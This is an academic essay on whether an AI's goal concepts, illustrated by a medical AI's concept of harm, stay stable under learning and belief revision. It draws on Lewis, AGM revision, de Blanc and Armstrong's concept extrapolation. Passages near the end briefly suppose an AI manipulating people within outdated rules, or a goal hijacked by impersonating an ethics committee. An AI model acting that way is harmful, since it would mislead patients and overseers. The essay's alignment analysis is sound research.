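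It is less clear that the evaluation belongs to the core of a thick concept. Pekka Väyrynen has argued that words like "rude" might only suggest an evaluation in conversation, without the evaluation being part of their meaning. If so, someone could fully have the concept HONEST and see nothing good about honesty. An AI with such a concept would know how to be honest but would need some other reason to be.

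In the collection that Burgess and colleagues edited, Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett describe the choice between such concepts as a trade-off. It is fairly clear that we should do what we ought to do, all things considered, but it is often very unclear what that is. It is easier to tell which acts BETRAYAL applies to, but harder to tell how much it matters that an act is a betrayal. McPherson and Plunkett are writing about how philosophers should frame their questions, but designers who choose a goal for an AI face a similar trade-off.

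HARM is somewhere in between. It has more descriptive content than GOOD, since broken bones and infections are examples of harm, but it depends on the idea of being badly off, which is evaluative. The hospital could replace it with the more descriptive concept INJURY and tell the AI to prevent injuries. People would agree more easily on the core of INJURY. But a surgeon injures a patient with every incision, so the AI would have to either oppose every operation or decide which injuries are worth causing. To decide that, it would need a concept like HARM or OUGHT.

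## Whether a small core settles what the goal is about

An AI could keep the same core for HARM while several different sets of outcomes might fit that core. The AI's goal would then be stable, but the core would not determine which outcomes the AI has to prevent. Devitt's rule, which counts an inference only if it helps determine reference, avoids this problem only if some small group of inferences determines what HARM refers to.

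### Naming whatever fits

The best-known method for identifying the things a set of claims is about comes from the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. Lewis explains it with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The names X, Y and Z are new to the listeners, but they understand every other word. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

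The method has three steps:

1. Write all the claims as one long sentence.
2. Replace each term that needs a definition with a variable, which gives a formula T[x1, …, xn].
3. Let the terms name the things that satisfy this formula, provided that only one set of things does.

If we apply this to the three candidates for the core of HARM, harm is the one thing x such that (1) a patient who suffers x is worse off than they would otherwise have been, (2) only a being that can fare well or badly can suffer x, and (3) the fact that an act would cause x is a reason against the act. "Worse off" and "reason" keep their ordinary meanings. Lewis calls such words O-terms, or old terms, because we already understood them. They don't have to describe anything observable.

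If the detective's story is true of nobody, Lewis says that "X" names nothing, just like "the moon of Venus". He makes an exception for small mistakes. If Y went to the attic at 11:37 and the detective said 11:17, the names still refer to the people who come nearest to fitting the story, as long as they come near enough and nobody else comes equally near.

The story might also be true of two trios, say Plum, Peacock and Mustard as well as Green, White and Scarlet. Carnap's version of the method implies that the names then refer to one of the trios, but doesn't specify which one. Lewis's earlier paper, *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), objects that any choice between them would be arbitrary. It concludes that the names refer to nothing, and that scientists can reasonably hope their theories will fit only one set of things.

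Under these rules, HARM may already fail to name anything. Its core compares how someone fares with how they would otherwise have fared, and it also links harm to reasons. These two parts conflict in the case of the kind words, so perhaps no property fits the whole core. We could weaken either part, but the two repairs would pick out different properties. If neither repair is closer to the original core, HARM names nothing, even though the AI has kept every inference in that core.

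A longer core is a stronger theory, and *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several sets of things but more likely to fit none. Each claim we add to a goal concept's core is also one more that the AI can't give up without losing the concept.

### Counting the classifications that fit

Suppose that a treatment can have four outcomes, a, b, c and d, and that each is a harm, a benefit or neither. This already assumes that nothing is both a harm and a benefit. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to classify the outcomes, and we can see how much each claim contributes by counting how many remain when we add it to the core.

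| Claims in the core | Classifications that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing is both a harm and a benefit | 81 |
| Also, there is at least one harm and at least one benefit | 50 |
| Also, a is a harm | 19 |
| Also, a, b, c and d run in that order from worst to best, anything worse than a harm is a harm, and anything better than a benefit is a benefit | 6 |

Of the 81 classifications, 16 contain no harms and 16 contain no benefits. One contains neither and so belongs to both groups, which leaves 81 − 31 = 50. Swapping harms and benefits in any of these 50 gives another of the 50, so they form 25 pairs. The core so far gives no reason to prefer one member of a pair to the other.

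The claim that a is a harm breaks this symmetry, because swapping harms and benefits in any classification that fits the claim would turn a into a benefit. There are 27 ways to classify the other three outcomes, and ruling out the 8 that contain no benefit leaves 19.

The ranking leaves six ways to label the four outcomes. If H stands for harm, N for neither and B for benefit, the labels from worst outcome to best are HNNB, HNBB, HBBB, HHNB, HHBB or HHHB. All six agree about a and d, and differ only in where harm stops and benefit starts. That difference could matter a great deal to patients, because an AI that used HHHB would try to prevent c, while one that used HBBB would have no reason to.

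On Lewis's rule, "harm" would name nothing here, because six classifications fit. Jackson and Pettit's formula for "right" doesn't require uniqueness. A similar formula for "harm" would count an outcome as a harm if *any* classification that fits the core does. That would make each of b and c both a harm and a benefit, which contradicts the first claim in the core. A more sensible rule would count an outcome as a harm only if all six classifications do. Then a is definitely a harm, d is definitely a benefit, and b and c are indeterminate. A hospital that cares mostly about preventing disasters might accept that.

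The ranking accounted for most of the narrowing of HARM. It makes the claim that a is a harm redundant, because if anything is a harm, the worst outcome is. But "a is worse than b" is itself an evaluation, so the core narrows down HARM this far only if something else has already settled what WORSE applies to.

### When a core amounts to a definition

Suppose we add to the core that exactly two of the four outcomes are harms. Since any outcome worse than a harm is also a harm, the harms must be the two worst outcomes, a and b. None of the claims in the core looks like a definition of "harm", but together they imply one: an outcome is a harm if and only if at least two outcomes are better than it.

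In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved a general theorem about theories in first-order logic, which can generalise about things such as patients and outcomes but not about their properties. Suppose that such a theory fixes a term's extension given the other terms, meaning that once we know what things there are and what the other terms apply to, at most one extension for this term makes the theory true. Beth's theorem says that the theory then implies an explicit definition of the term using the others.

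This is a problem for molecularists who hope that HARM can have a core without a definition. If the core is first-order and settles what HARM applies to in every situation consistent with it, then it implies a definition of "harm". Philosophers have looked for one for decades and keep finding counterexamples. We can also use the theorem to show that a core is too weak. The six classifications above have the same ranking but differ on what counts as harm, so that core implies no definition of "harm" in terms of the ranking.

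Lewis's method is less demanding, because it requires only that a single set of things fits the theory in the actual world. If every treatment on a ward ends in either a or d, only one classification fits the core with the ranking, even though that core implies no definition. But if a new drug made b possible as well, three classifications would fit, and the core would no longer settle whether b was a harm. The AI's concept would then be less definite, even though its inferences had not changed.

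### Newman's objection

So far "worse" has kept its ordinary meaning. A theory that gets all content from inference can't assume that meaning, because it must also explain what WORSE is about. It would have to replace "worse" with a variable. It would also have to drop the claims that a is a harm and that a, b, c and d come in that order, because both depend on the letters already naming particular outcomes. The core would then require only that there is at least one harm and one benefit, and that there is *some* way of ordering the outcomes with the harms at one end and the benefits at the other.

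Each of the 50 classifications meets this requirement, because we can order the outcomes by listing its harms first, then the outcomes that are neither harms nor benefits, then its benefits. What is left of the ranking therefore no longer excludes any of them.

The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that through science we can learn only the structure of the physical world. If we know only that some relation arranges things in a certain pattern, we know hardly anything except how many things there are, because any collection of the right size has relations that arrange it in that pattern. Replacing all the theoretical terms of physics with variables would create much the same problem, since the result would be true as long as the theory got the observations right and the world contained enough things.

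Lewis has a good reply for scientific theories. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* discusses John Winnie's proof that no theory can fit only one set of things, and answers that the proof relies on letting old terms such as "bigger than" change their meaning when they apply to theoretical entities. If we hold those meanings fixed, most of the unwanted interpretations disappear. Scientists are entitled to do this because they understood "bigger than" before they had the theory.

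The reply is less helpful for an account of what all of an AI's concepts are about, because such an account can't treat any of them as already understood. Something other than inference between thoughts has to tie at least a few of the concepts to the world. This might be perception, action, or the history of the AI's training.

### The permutation problem

Michael Smith raised a related difficulty for moral terms in *The Moral Problem* (1994), with colour words as the main illustration. People agree that red things look red in good light and that red is more similar to orange than to yellow, and that yellow things look yellow in good light and that yellow is more similar to green than to blue. If we replace every colour word with a variable, both pairs of platitudes become the same formula: things that are x look x in good light, and x is more similar to y than to z. We could then swap the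 colours without making any platitude false.

Smith has since described folk moral concepts as central to the book, but platitudes about them may be just as symmetrical. If most of what we believe about rightness connects it with goodness, obligation and other moral notions, different properties might be able to swap positions in the network. The swap between harm and benefit is a simple example.

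The obvious reply is that folk morality also contains many nonmoral words, which stay the same when we replace the moral ones. Jackson and Pettit's theory has such words in its clauses about killing and promises, and in the counted example a single claim of the same kind, that a is a harm, was enough to prevent the swap. The reply works, but it is awkward for a molecularist because the claims that tie a concept to the world are often the ones that learning could overturn. "Moderate fevers are harmful" also connects harm with something described in nonmoral terms, and the AI gave it up. A designer would therefore have to choose claims that no discovery is likely to overturn, such as that agony is a harm.

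Claims about the AI's motivation can't replace these claims. Suppose we add to the core that the AI tries to prevent whatever it classes as a harm and to bring about whatever it classes as a benefit. We could then tell which of its two concepts is HARM, if either is. But an AI that tried to prevent outcome a and one that tried to prevent outcome d could both fit this description, so it doesn't settle which outcomes are harms.

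It also wouldn't be enough for the AI to intend to mean by "harm" whatever doctors mean. Jackson and Pettit describe someone who knows little about boxing but accepts, on the word of people who know more, that John Doe "lost on a TKO". That person will still want to ask what a TKO is. Even if the AI did succeed in meaning the same thing as doctors, that wouldn't settle what either of them means.

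### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons use a thought experiment to argue that two communities could use moral words in the same way while different properties guided their use. As *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) explains the case, people on Earth call acts wrong in response to properties that matter to a consequentialist, such as lowering overall utility. On Moral Twin Earth, people otherwise much like us respond to properties that matter to a deontologist, such as breaking a duty.

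The target is Richard Boyd's theory, on which a moral term refers to the natural properties that causally regulate its use. Suppose an Earthling says that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says that it isn't. On Boyd's theory, their words refer to different properties. As *Moral Kombat* puts it, one speaker asserts P and the other denies a different claim, Q, so they aren't disagreeing. This is right for Oscar and his twin when they talk about "water", but it seems wrong for ethics, where most people would say that the two speakers disagree about what to do. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* takes the essence of the objection to be that causal theories of reference suit names and natural kinds but not moral terms. Horgan and Timmons have also used the same kind of argument against moral functionalism.

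No source applies the case to the medical AI, but we can imagine two hospitals that train copies of it on different records. Staff at one hospital wrote "harm" when a patient ended up worse off, and staff at the other wrote it when someone had failed in a duty to a patient. Both copies try to prevent what they call harm and treat it as a reason against an act. But if a surgeon operates without consent and the patient recovers fully, only the second copy classifies this as harm. If the copies share the concept HARM, either the inferences they share don't fix its extension by themselves, or one copy is badly wrong about its own concept. If they don't share it, two systems can both pass a test for the core of HARM and still have different goals.

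In *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, Rubin (2014) takes the second option and accepts that the speakers in the original case don't disagree. Jorn Sonderholm argues that our intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) proposes instead that moral terms refer to moral kinds, by analogy with natural kinds such as water. The beliefs people happen to hold wouldn't determine the extension of "good", so people with very different moral views could still disagree about the same thing. An AI's goal would then be very stable. But, as with water, the AI and the hospital might not know what the goal was about until someone discovered the nature of the kind.

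Others look for a single role that both sets of properties might fill, such as satisfying important human needs. People in the Americas once met their nutritional needs with potatoes, corn and quinoa, and people in Southeast Asia met theirs with rice, fish and greens. Perhaps a consequentialist code and a deontological one similarly meet the same social needs, and "wrong" on both planets refers to a property defined by those needs. The two communities would then be talking about the same thing, and if one code met the needs better, its users would be closer to the truth.

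*The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* objects that both codes might fill the role perfectly. That is quite likely if the role is functional, because different things can often perform the same function equally well. Cats and macaques both see, although their brains do it somewhat differently. The two communities would then keep disagreeing even if they knew all the facts, and nothing about the role would favour either side. Defenders of the common role must either accept controversial conclusions about ethics or make substantial assumptions about the world to rule this out. Similarly, if two trios fitted the story told by Lewis's detective, nothing in the story would favour either trio.

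Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, questions whether disagreement requires a shared concept. In one of Robinson's dialogues, two people argue about whether a room has a sofa, because one thinks a sofa must have a back and the other doesn't. Once they notice this, they have nothing left to argue about. In another, two people argue about euthanasia. Human life is sacrosanct under one speaker's concept of what is right, while well-being and autonomy take priority under the other's. They too apply their words by different criteria, but it seems absurd to tell them that they don't really disagree. Robinson concludes that people with different moral concepts can still have a kind of real disagreement.

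This is a plausible account of why the people in Horgan and Timmons's case seem to disagree. If it is right, their apparent disagreement is not evidence that they share a concept, which removes one argument against molecularism. But it does little to help the two hospitals, because different outcomes would satisfy the two copies' goals whether or not their arguments counted as disagreements.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Timothy Williamson's reply to a similar case, in which communities with different evaluative concepts both express truths. Williamson adds that one community's concepts may be more natural than the other's, meaning that they better match real divisions in the world. The comments accept this point but argue that the underlying problem concerns action, not truth or reference. Even if a hospital learned exactly what each copy's word "harm" referred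 to, it would still have to decide which of the two things it wanted an AI to prevent.

### AI systems with alien concepts

The two copies at least have concepts that doctors can understand. Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that an AI's concepts might have contents that no human concept has. Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It finds this factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. We might have no word or phrase for what these have in common. Even if the AI produces English sentences, they might not mean what they would mean if we said them.

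Cappelen and Dever apply this to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. If an AI has no concept of injury or harm, we can't give it this law, but they think we could look for a suitable substitute among its concepts. We might ask whether facts about human flourishing determine what one of its concepts represents, or whether the concept does for the AI what the distinction between flourishing and failing to flourish does for us.

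They also describe ways to connect contents that we can't translate into each other. Some philosophers think "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, whereas "I am in pain" reports it, but people move easily between the two. An alien content might also resemble or overlap with one of ours. That may be enough for conversation, but it is riskier for a goal. A concept that matches HARM in every case doctors have seen could differ from it on a new treatment.

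Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes three kinds of alien content in Cappelen and Dever's discussion:

- **Strange predicates.** The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that are green and observed before some future time, or blue and not observed before then. An AI might have simple concepts that seem as odd to us as this one.
- **Unfamiliar parts of sentences.** The AI's sentences might have truth conditions but contain nothing that works like a name or a predicate.
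- **Sentences without truth conditions.** The AI's sentences might instead express something like constraints on probabilities.

Eklund doesn't count the strange predicates as alien, because they have the same logical structure as ordinary ones. He thinks the other two kinds of language are possible, mainly because he finds no good argument that they aren't. He is much more cautious about whether existing AI systems use them. If linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition are right that people rely on innate structures specific to language, a system that learned English by more general methods might produce familiar sentences with an unfamiliar underlying structure. But Eklund calls this speculation, and grants that the most reasonable view may be that the system's sentences mean the same as ours. He finds it easier to imagine that a language an AI developed for itself would be alien.

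These structural possibilities would undermine the Ramsey–Lewis method. The method starts with a sentence that is true or false and replaces one of its terms with a variable. If the AI's representations had no terms, there would be nothing to replace, and if they had no truth conditions, it would make no sense to look for whatever makes the result true. A designer would then need a different account of what it takes to satisfy the AI's goal.

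The strange predicates that Eklund sets aside may be a more practical worry, because they leave the form of the core intact. Suppose the AI has the concept HARM*, which applies to harms before 2030 and to benefits afterwards, along with WORSE* and REASON AGAINST*, which also reverse in 2030. Every inference that connects HARM with WORSE and REASON AGAINST has a counterpart that connects the starred concepts. The AI would make all the inferences in the core and give the right verdict on every case in the hospital's records. The hospital could detect this reversal by asking about a patient in 2031. But a concept could just as easily reverse for a rare blood type or an unusual combination of drugs, and the hospital would have to think of asking about those too.

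## Revising beliefs around a protected core

Suppose the hospital has found the three inferences that form the core of HARM, and they settle which outcomes the medical AI has to prevent. The AI could still stop making one of these inferences. If the inference is constitutive, the AI would then no longer have the concept of harm, but that doesn't make it any less likely to stop. Similarly, a triangle must have three sides, but that doesn't make a paper triangle any harder to cut into another shape.

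Suppose the AI makes 1,000 inferences with HARM, including the three in the core. Each time it revises its beliefs, it replaces one of the 1,000, chosen at random, with a new one. The core survives one revision with a probability of 0.997, and n revisions with a probability of 0.997ⁿ, which is about 74% for 100 revisions and about 5% for 1,000. Even a core of one inference would survive 1,000 revisions only 37% of the time, so a small core isn't enough to keep a goal stable.

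Real agents don't give up beliefs at random, because some beliefs are more entrenched than others. A molecularist should distinguish the inferences that HARM requires, which determine the concept's identity, from the AI's most entrenched beliefs about harm, even though Quine's arguments suggested that the two might be the same. For example, an AI could be surer that drug D is dangerous than that harmed patients are worse off, and it would then be more likely to change its concept of harm than its prescriptions.

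### Which beliefs give way

The standard theory of how an agent should change its beliefs is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything that follows from its members. Real agents don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the agent is committed to believing. The model has three operations:

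- expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing;
- contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough sentences that the rest no longer imply p;
- revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

An agent can revise by p in two steps: it contracts K so that K no longer implies not-p, and then adds p.

To apply this to the medical AI, we have to write its inferences as general claims. Suppose it believes:

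- c: whatever harms patients leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been;
- f: moderate fevers harm patients.

For simplicity, let d be the discovery that moderate fevers don't leave patients worse off. Since c and f together imply that d is false, the AI can't accept d and keep both c and f. It has to look for the largest subsets of K that don't imply not-d. Some of these contain c and some contain f, but none contains both, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one subset to another.

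Gärdenfors proposed that agents choose which beliefs to give up by entrenchment. Beliefs that explain more, or are more useful in deliberation, are more entrenched, so an agent should generally give up a single factual statement before a law of nature. Suppose c and f are the AI's only grounds for denying d. If c is more entrenched, the AI keeps c and drops f, its belief about fever, as a molecularist would hope. But if the AI has read thousands of records in which doctors treated fevers as harmful, f may be more entrenched, in which case the AI will drop c and a routine medical paper will have changed the AI's concept of harm.

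Under Gärdenfors's rules for entrenchment, a claim is never more entrenched than anything it implies, and a conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its parts. The core claims, taken together, are therefore exactly as entrenched as the least entrenched of them. Only logical truths have the highest rank, so the AI could in principle give up any claim about harm, however entrenched it was.

The basic rules of the AGM model don't guarantee that an agent will keep beliefs unrelated to the discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent could satisfy them by keeping only the new information and its consequences whenever that information contradicted K. After reading one paper about fever that contradicted K, the AI could give up the rest of its beliefs about medicine. Some logicians have added rules that confine a change to relevant beliefs, where two claims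 are relevant to each other if they share some indispensable vocabulary. Such rules would protect the AI's beliefs about the cafeteria, but they wouldn't protect c, because c and f are both about harm.

### Sentences that an agent never gives up

In 1997 Makinson proposed screened revision, in which an agent has a set of protected sentences. It works in two steps:

1. The agent checks whether a new sentence is consistent with the protected sentences it believes. If not, it rejects the new sentence and changes nothing.
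2. If the new sentence passes, the agent revises its beliefs in the usual way, except that it may not remove a protected sentence.

Makinson describes the protected material as a priori in the abstract on PhilArchive, but the procedure would work with any consistent set of sentences. For example, the hospital could protect the claim that drug D is harmful, even though that claim is not part of the concept of harm.

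Suppose instead that the AI protects c. The fever discovery is consistent with c, which doesn't mention fever, so the AI accepts the discovery. It then has to give up either c or f, and since c is protected, it gives up f. It does this however many records it has read, so c no longer has to be more entrenched than every belief that might conflict with it.

Screened revision works less well when the evidence conflicts with the core itself. Take the case of the two nurses and the wrong dose. Doctors could tell the AI two things:

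- h: the first nurse's dose harmed the patient;
- n: it didn't leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

Each claim is consistent with c on its own, but the two together are not. The AI's final beliefs therefore depend on how the doctors report the claims.

| What the doctors report | What the AI does | What it then believes about the dose |
|---|---|---|
| h and n, as one sentence | rejects the whole report | whatever it believed before |
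| h, and later n | accepts n and gives up h | it did no harm |
| n, and later h | accepts h and gives up n | it did harm, and she would otherwise have been better off |

The last row is the most worrying. To protect its claim about harm, the AI gives up a true belief about what would have happened to the patient, and perhaps also its belief that the second nurse was about to make the same mistake. A hospital that investigates errors needs the AI to get such facts right.

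Logicians have also studied selective revision, in which an agent accepts only part of what it hears. The AI could accept n from the joint report and reject h. It would then be right about the second nurse but would still deny that the first nurse did any harm. Somebody would also have to write the rule for choosing which part to accept.

Booth (2005), in *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision*, studies how an agent revises its beliefs as information keeps arriving. If ordinary information can never change the protected beliefs, the agent will reject a sentence that contradicts them even after hearing it a billion times. Booth thinks this can be reasonable when one source is repeating itself. It seems much less reasonable if a thousand doctors independently report cases like that of the two nurses.

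Booth therefore adds a second kind of input, which can change the protected beliefs. In his example, a six-year-old comes home and says he had lunch at school with King Gustav. His parent is certain that the king wouldn't be at a local school, and dismisses the story. Then the television news reports that the king visited a local school that day. The parent trusts the news enough to give up this protected belief, and can now accept the child's story too. To reconsider an input it rejected, the agent must remember it, so in Booth's formal construction the agent keeps one list of ordinary inputs and another of inputs that can change the core.

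The hospital could reserve the second kind of input for its ethics committee. If the committee ruled that a mistake can harm a patient even when another mistake would have done the same, the AI would give up c and go back to the doctors' report. If c was constitutive of HARM, the AI would then have a new concept and so a new goal. But this wouldn't be content drift, because the committee would have chosen the change. The drawback is that anyone who could impersonate the committee could rewrite the goal.

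An agent's entrenchment ordering can also change while its beliefs stay the same. After a year of reading about preemption, the AI might still assert c but be ready to drop it at the next difficult case. If the hospital relied on entrenchment but tested only the AI's beliefs, it would miss this change.

Even strict protection covers only the core sentence, not the beliefs used to apply it. An AI that never gives up "whatever harms patients leaves them worse off" can still change its mind about what leaves them worse off. If it decided that nothing could make a sedated patient worse off, it would infer, without giving up the protected sentence, that nothing could harm such a patient.

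### Translating a goal into a new model

Screened revision assumes that the agent can state its new beliefs in its old vocabulary. In an ontological crisis this fails, because the agent's new model doesn't contain the things that its goal mentions. de Blanc proposes a way to carry the goal over. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each state of the old model a number for how good it is, and the method gives numbers to the states of the new model as follows:

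1. Describe each model as a finite set of states. For each action, list the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and for each state, list the probabilities of what the agent will observe.
2. Look for a translation from new states to old ones and another from old states to new ones. A translation can be uncertain, so one new state might correspond to either of two old states with a probability of 50% each.
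3. Choose the two translations that let each model imitate the other best. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, works out the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about observations.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it might correspond to, weighted by their probabilities.

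For the third step, de Blanc adds up the mismatches using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A program starts with random translations and keeps making small changes that reduce the total.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

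| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is what most people would expect.

The result is less clear for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. The same translation gives the fourth square in the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the agent would go to the square next to the right end. But its designer might have meant the third square from the left. In the old corridor, both descriptions picked out the same square, so the utility function did not distinguish between them.

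De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The translation depends on every transition in both models, so the method has no protected core and is closer to Jackman's moderate holism than to molecularism. The two models are linked by the agent's actions and observations, which stay the same. This ties the goal to something outside the agent's inferences, but it could be dangerous in a hospital. If two patients look alike to the AI and respond alike to everything it does, the method has no basis for distinguishing them, even if only one is in pain.

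### Goals that rest on a mistake

Sometimes the new model has nothing that corresponds to the old goal. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, imagines a medieval machine whose makers believe witches cause disease. It kills as many witches as it can and measures its success by the level of disease, until it notices the killing makes no difference. Pärnpuu finds it hard to see what could justify replacing witches with bacteria and viruses in such a goal. By contrast, a Christian who helped the poor because of the Bible's teachings might lose her faith but keep helping them out of common decency, so her goal would survive with a new justification.

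It is harder to say what should survive when one mistaken belief supports almost all of someone's values. Suppose a woman judges nearly every act by whether it makes her ancestors happy, and believes that they are still around to be happy or sad. Then she learns that they aren't. She could respond in several ways:

- give up every value that depended on the ancestors;
- keep all her values and stop justifying them by the ancestors;
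- go on trying to "make the ancestors happy" in some more abstract sense;
- keep most of her values, but change those that ancestor worship had distorted.

Screened revision would serve her badly. Suppose she protects the claim that an act is good if and only if it makes her ancestors happy. Her discovery is consistent with this claim, so she accepts it and concludes that nothing is good. She ends up like an agent that accepts its core only conditionally and finds that nothing satisfies the condition. If she also protects the claim that some acts are good, the discovery contradicts her protected claims, so she rejects it and goes on serving ancestors who don't exist. The last response on the list is probably the most sensible, but it requires her to revise the claim about ancestors that she was protecting.

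### Extending a concept

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has worked for several years on how an AI could make revisions of this kind. He calls the problem "model splintering" and the solution "concept extrapolation". The main example in *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, is death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and start it again. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The features that people had grouped together as death no longer always occurred together, like the two descriptions of the third square in de Blanc's corridor. People now generally define death as brain death, and they might have to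 change the definition again if doctors learned to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues say that an extrapolated concept should preserve as much of the old meaning as possible.

Some concepts have one obvious successor and others have several. Stuart Armstrong says in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that the concept of energy before relativity has a clear continuation after it. Temperature has at least two continuations, the quantity physicists define and the feeling of hot or cold psychologists study. HARM may be more like temperature, because the comparison with how a patient would otherwise have fared and the causal account each continue part of what people meant by it.

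Armstrong's group built a test of whether a system can detect such a split. In the training images, smiling people have the word "happy" written over them and other people have the word "sad". A system rewarded for the happy images could be learning about faces or about text. When it later receives an image of a smiling face labelled "sad", it should produce both possible continuations of its goal, one based on faces and one based on text. Hundreds of features in an image could in principle vary separately, but the new images show which ones actually do. This is some evidence that an AI could detect a splintering concept without a list of core inferences. But the test involves two features that are easy to see, and the features of harm may be much harder to separate.

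An AI that finds several continuations has to decide what to do. Armstrong suggests a cautious compromise, such as adding the logarithms of an option's scores under each candidate goal. Suppose one treatment scores 100 on one account of harm and 1 on the other, while a second treatment scores 30 on both. If the scores are simply added, the first treatment wins by 101 to 60. With base-10 logarithms, the second wins by about 2.95 to 2, because it does reasonably well on both accounts.

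The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objects that the candidates might be exact opposites. Evidence that someone wants a high bank balance might equally suggest that they want a high balance only until some arbitrary date and a low one afterwards. No compromise would satisfy both. Armstrong concedes that cautious compromise is more of a placeholder than a full method. He would ignore such sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to one. This rule is sensible for an AI choosing between interpretations of its goal. It wouldn't help with an AI whose training had already given it a concept like HARM*, which reverses in 2030, because that AI would treat its own concept as the one to continue.

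Armstrong developed these ideas further in *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026). People state goals such as saving lives in terms of the features of some model, and nobody can define those features rigorously for every possible future. "Prevent human suffering" is still a meaningful instruction, because people know what it means in typical cases and have some idea of how to extend it to others. Armstrong argues that an AI needs the same ability, since a powerful optimiser will search for unusual ways to achieve its goal, where a definition is most likely to fail. With this ability, an AI could be given a short list of principles. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo understands that he has to throw the ring into the fires of Mount Doom without being told not to rename his own house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. The argument gives a good reason to want such an AI, but no method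 for building one.

A molecularist can accept some of this. A stopped heart may always have been just a sign of death, as paralysis was a sign of polio, and the core of the concept may have been the permanent end of a life. But people can say this now because they know which features can occur separately. A designer in 1900 would have had good reason to choose the stopped heart as the core, because it was clear and easy to measure.

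### The cost of protecting mistakes

The more claims the hospital protects, the more likely it is to protect a mistake. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a core of three claims would have about a 14% chance of containing a mistake, and a core of ten about a 40% chance. The same applies to any written statement of values that developers want an AI to follow rigidly.

Moral mistakes may be the hardest to notice. Armstrong cites the American Declaration of Independence's claim that all men are created equal. He thinks this claim leads fairly directly to votes for women, although its authors did not intend this. An agent that protected the authors' understanding of equality would have rejected the suffragettes' arguments however often it heard them.

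An agent that protects none of its beliefs can also return to old mistakes. The most disputed rule of the AGM model, Recovery, requires that if an agent gives up a belief and then adds it back, all its original beliefs return. Suppose the AI gives up its belief that some fevers harm patients, and with it the belief that moderate fevers do. Later it learns that very high fevers are harmful. This implies that some fevers harm patients, so by Recovery the AI must again believe that moderate fevers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which someone who used to believe that George is a mass murderer cannot come to believe that he is a shoplifter without also believing again that he is a mass murderer.

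Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here only for himself, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AIs will have to extend human concepts to situations that people have never faced. He thinks they should do so by the kind of reflection that people would endorse. Philosophers often describe such reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which they compare a general principle with their judgments about particular cases and adjust either one until the two fit. In the case of the two nurses, an AI that reasoned this way could keep the judgment that the dose was harmful and weaken the claim that harmed patients are always worse off.

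Carlsmith calls this philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. For instance, people might disagree about whether existing morality allows medical experiments on pigs and still care a great deal about how someone answers the question. He expects very capable AIs to know how people would extend their concepts. The harder problem is making AIs disposed to extend concepts that way themselves.

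His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric does. An AI that could predict people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser would constantly face cases that existing practice doesn't settle. A list of forbidden methods would soon be out of date. Armstrong makes a similar point about an AI that keeps to people's present understanding of pressure and trickery. It could push them into a situation where they would need a new understanding, without doing anything wrong by the old one.

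The AI couldn't always ask people, either. There might be no time, or the situation might be too complicated to explain. And the AI might know that people would approve if it described the situation one way and object if it described it another way, so it couldn't ask without influencing the answer.

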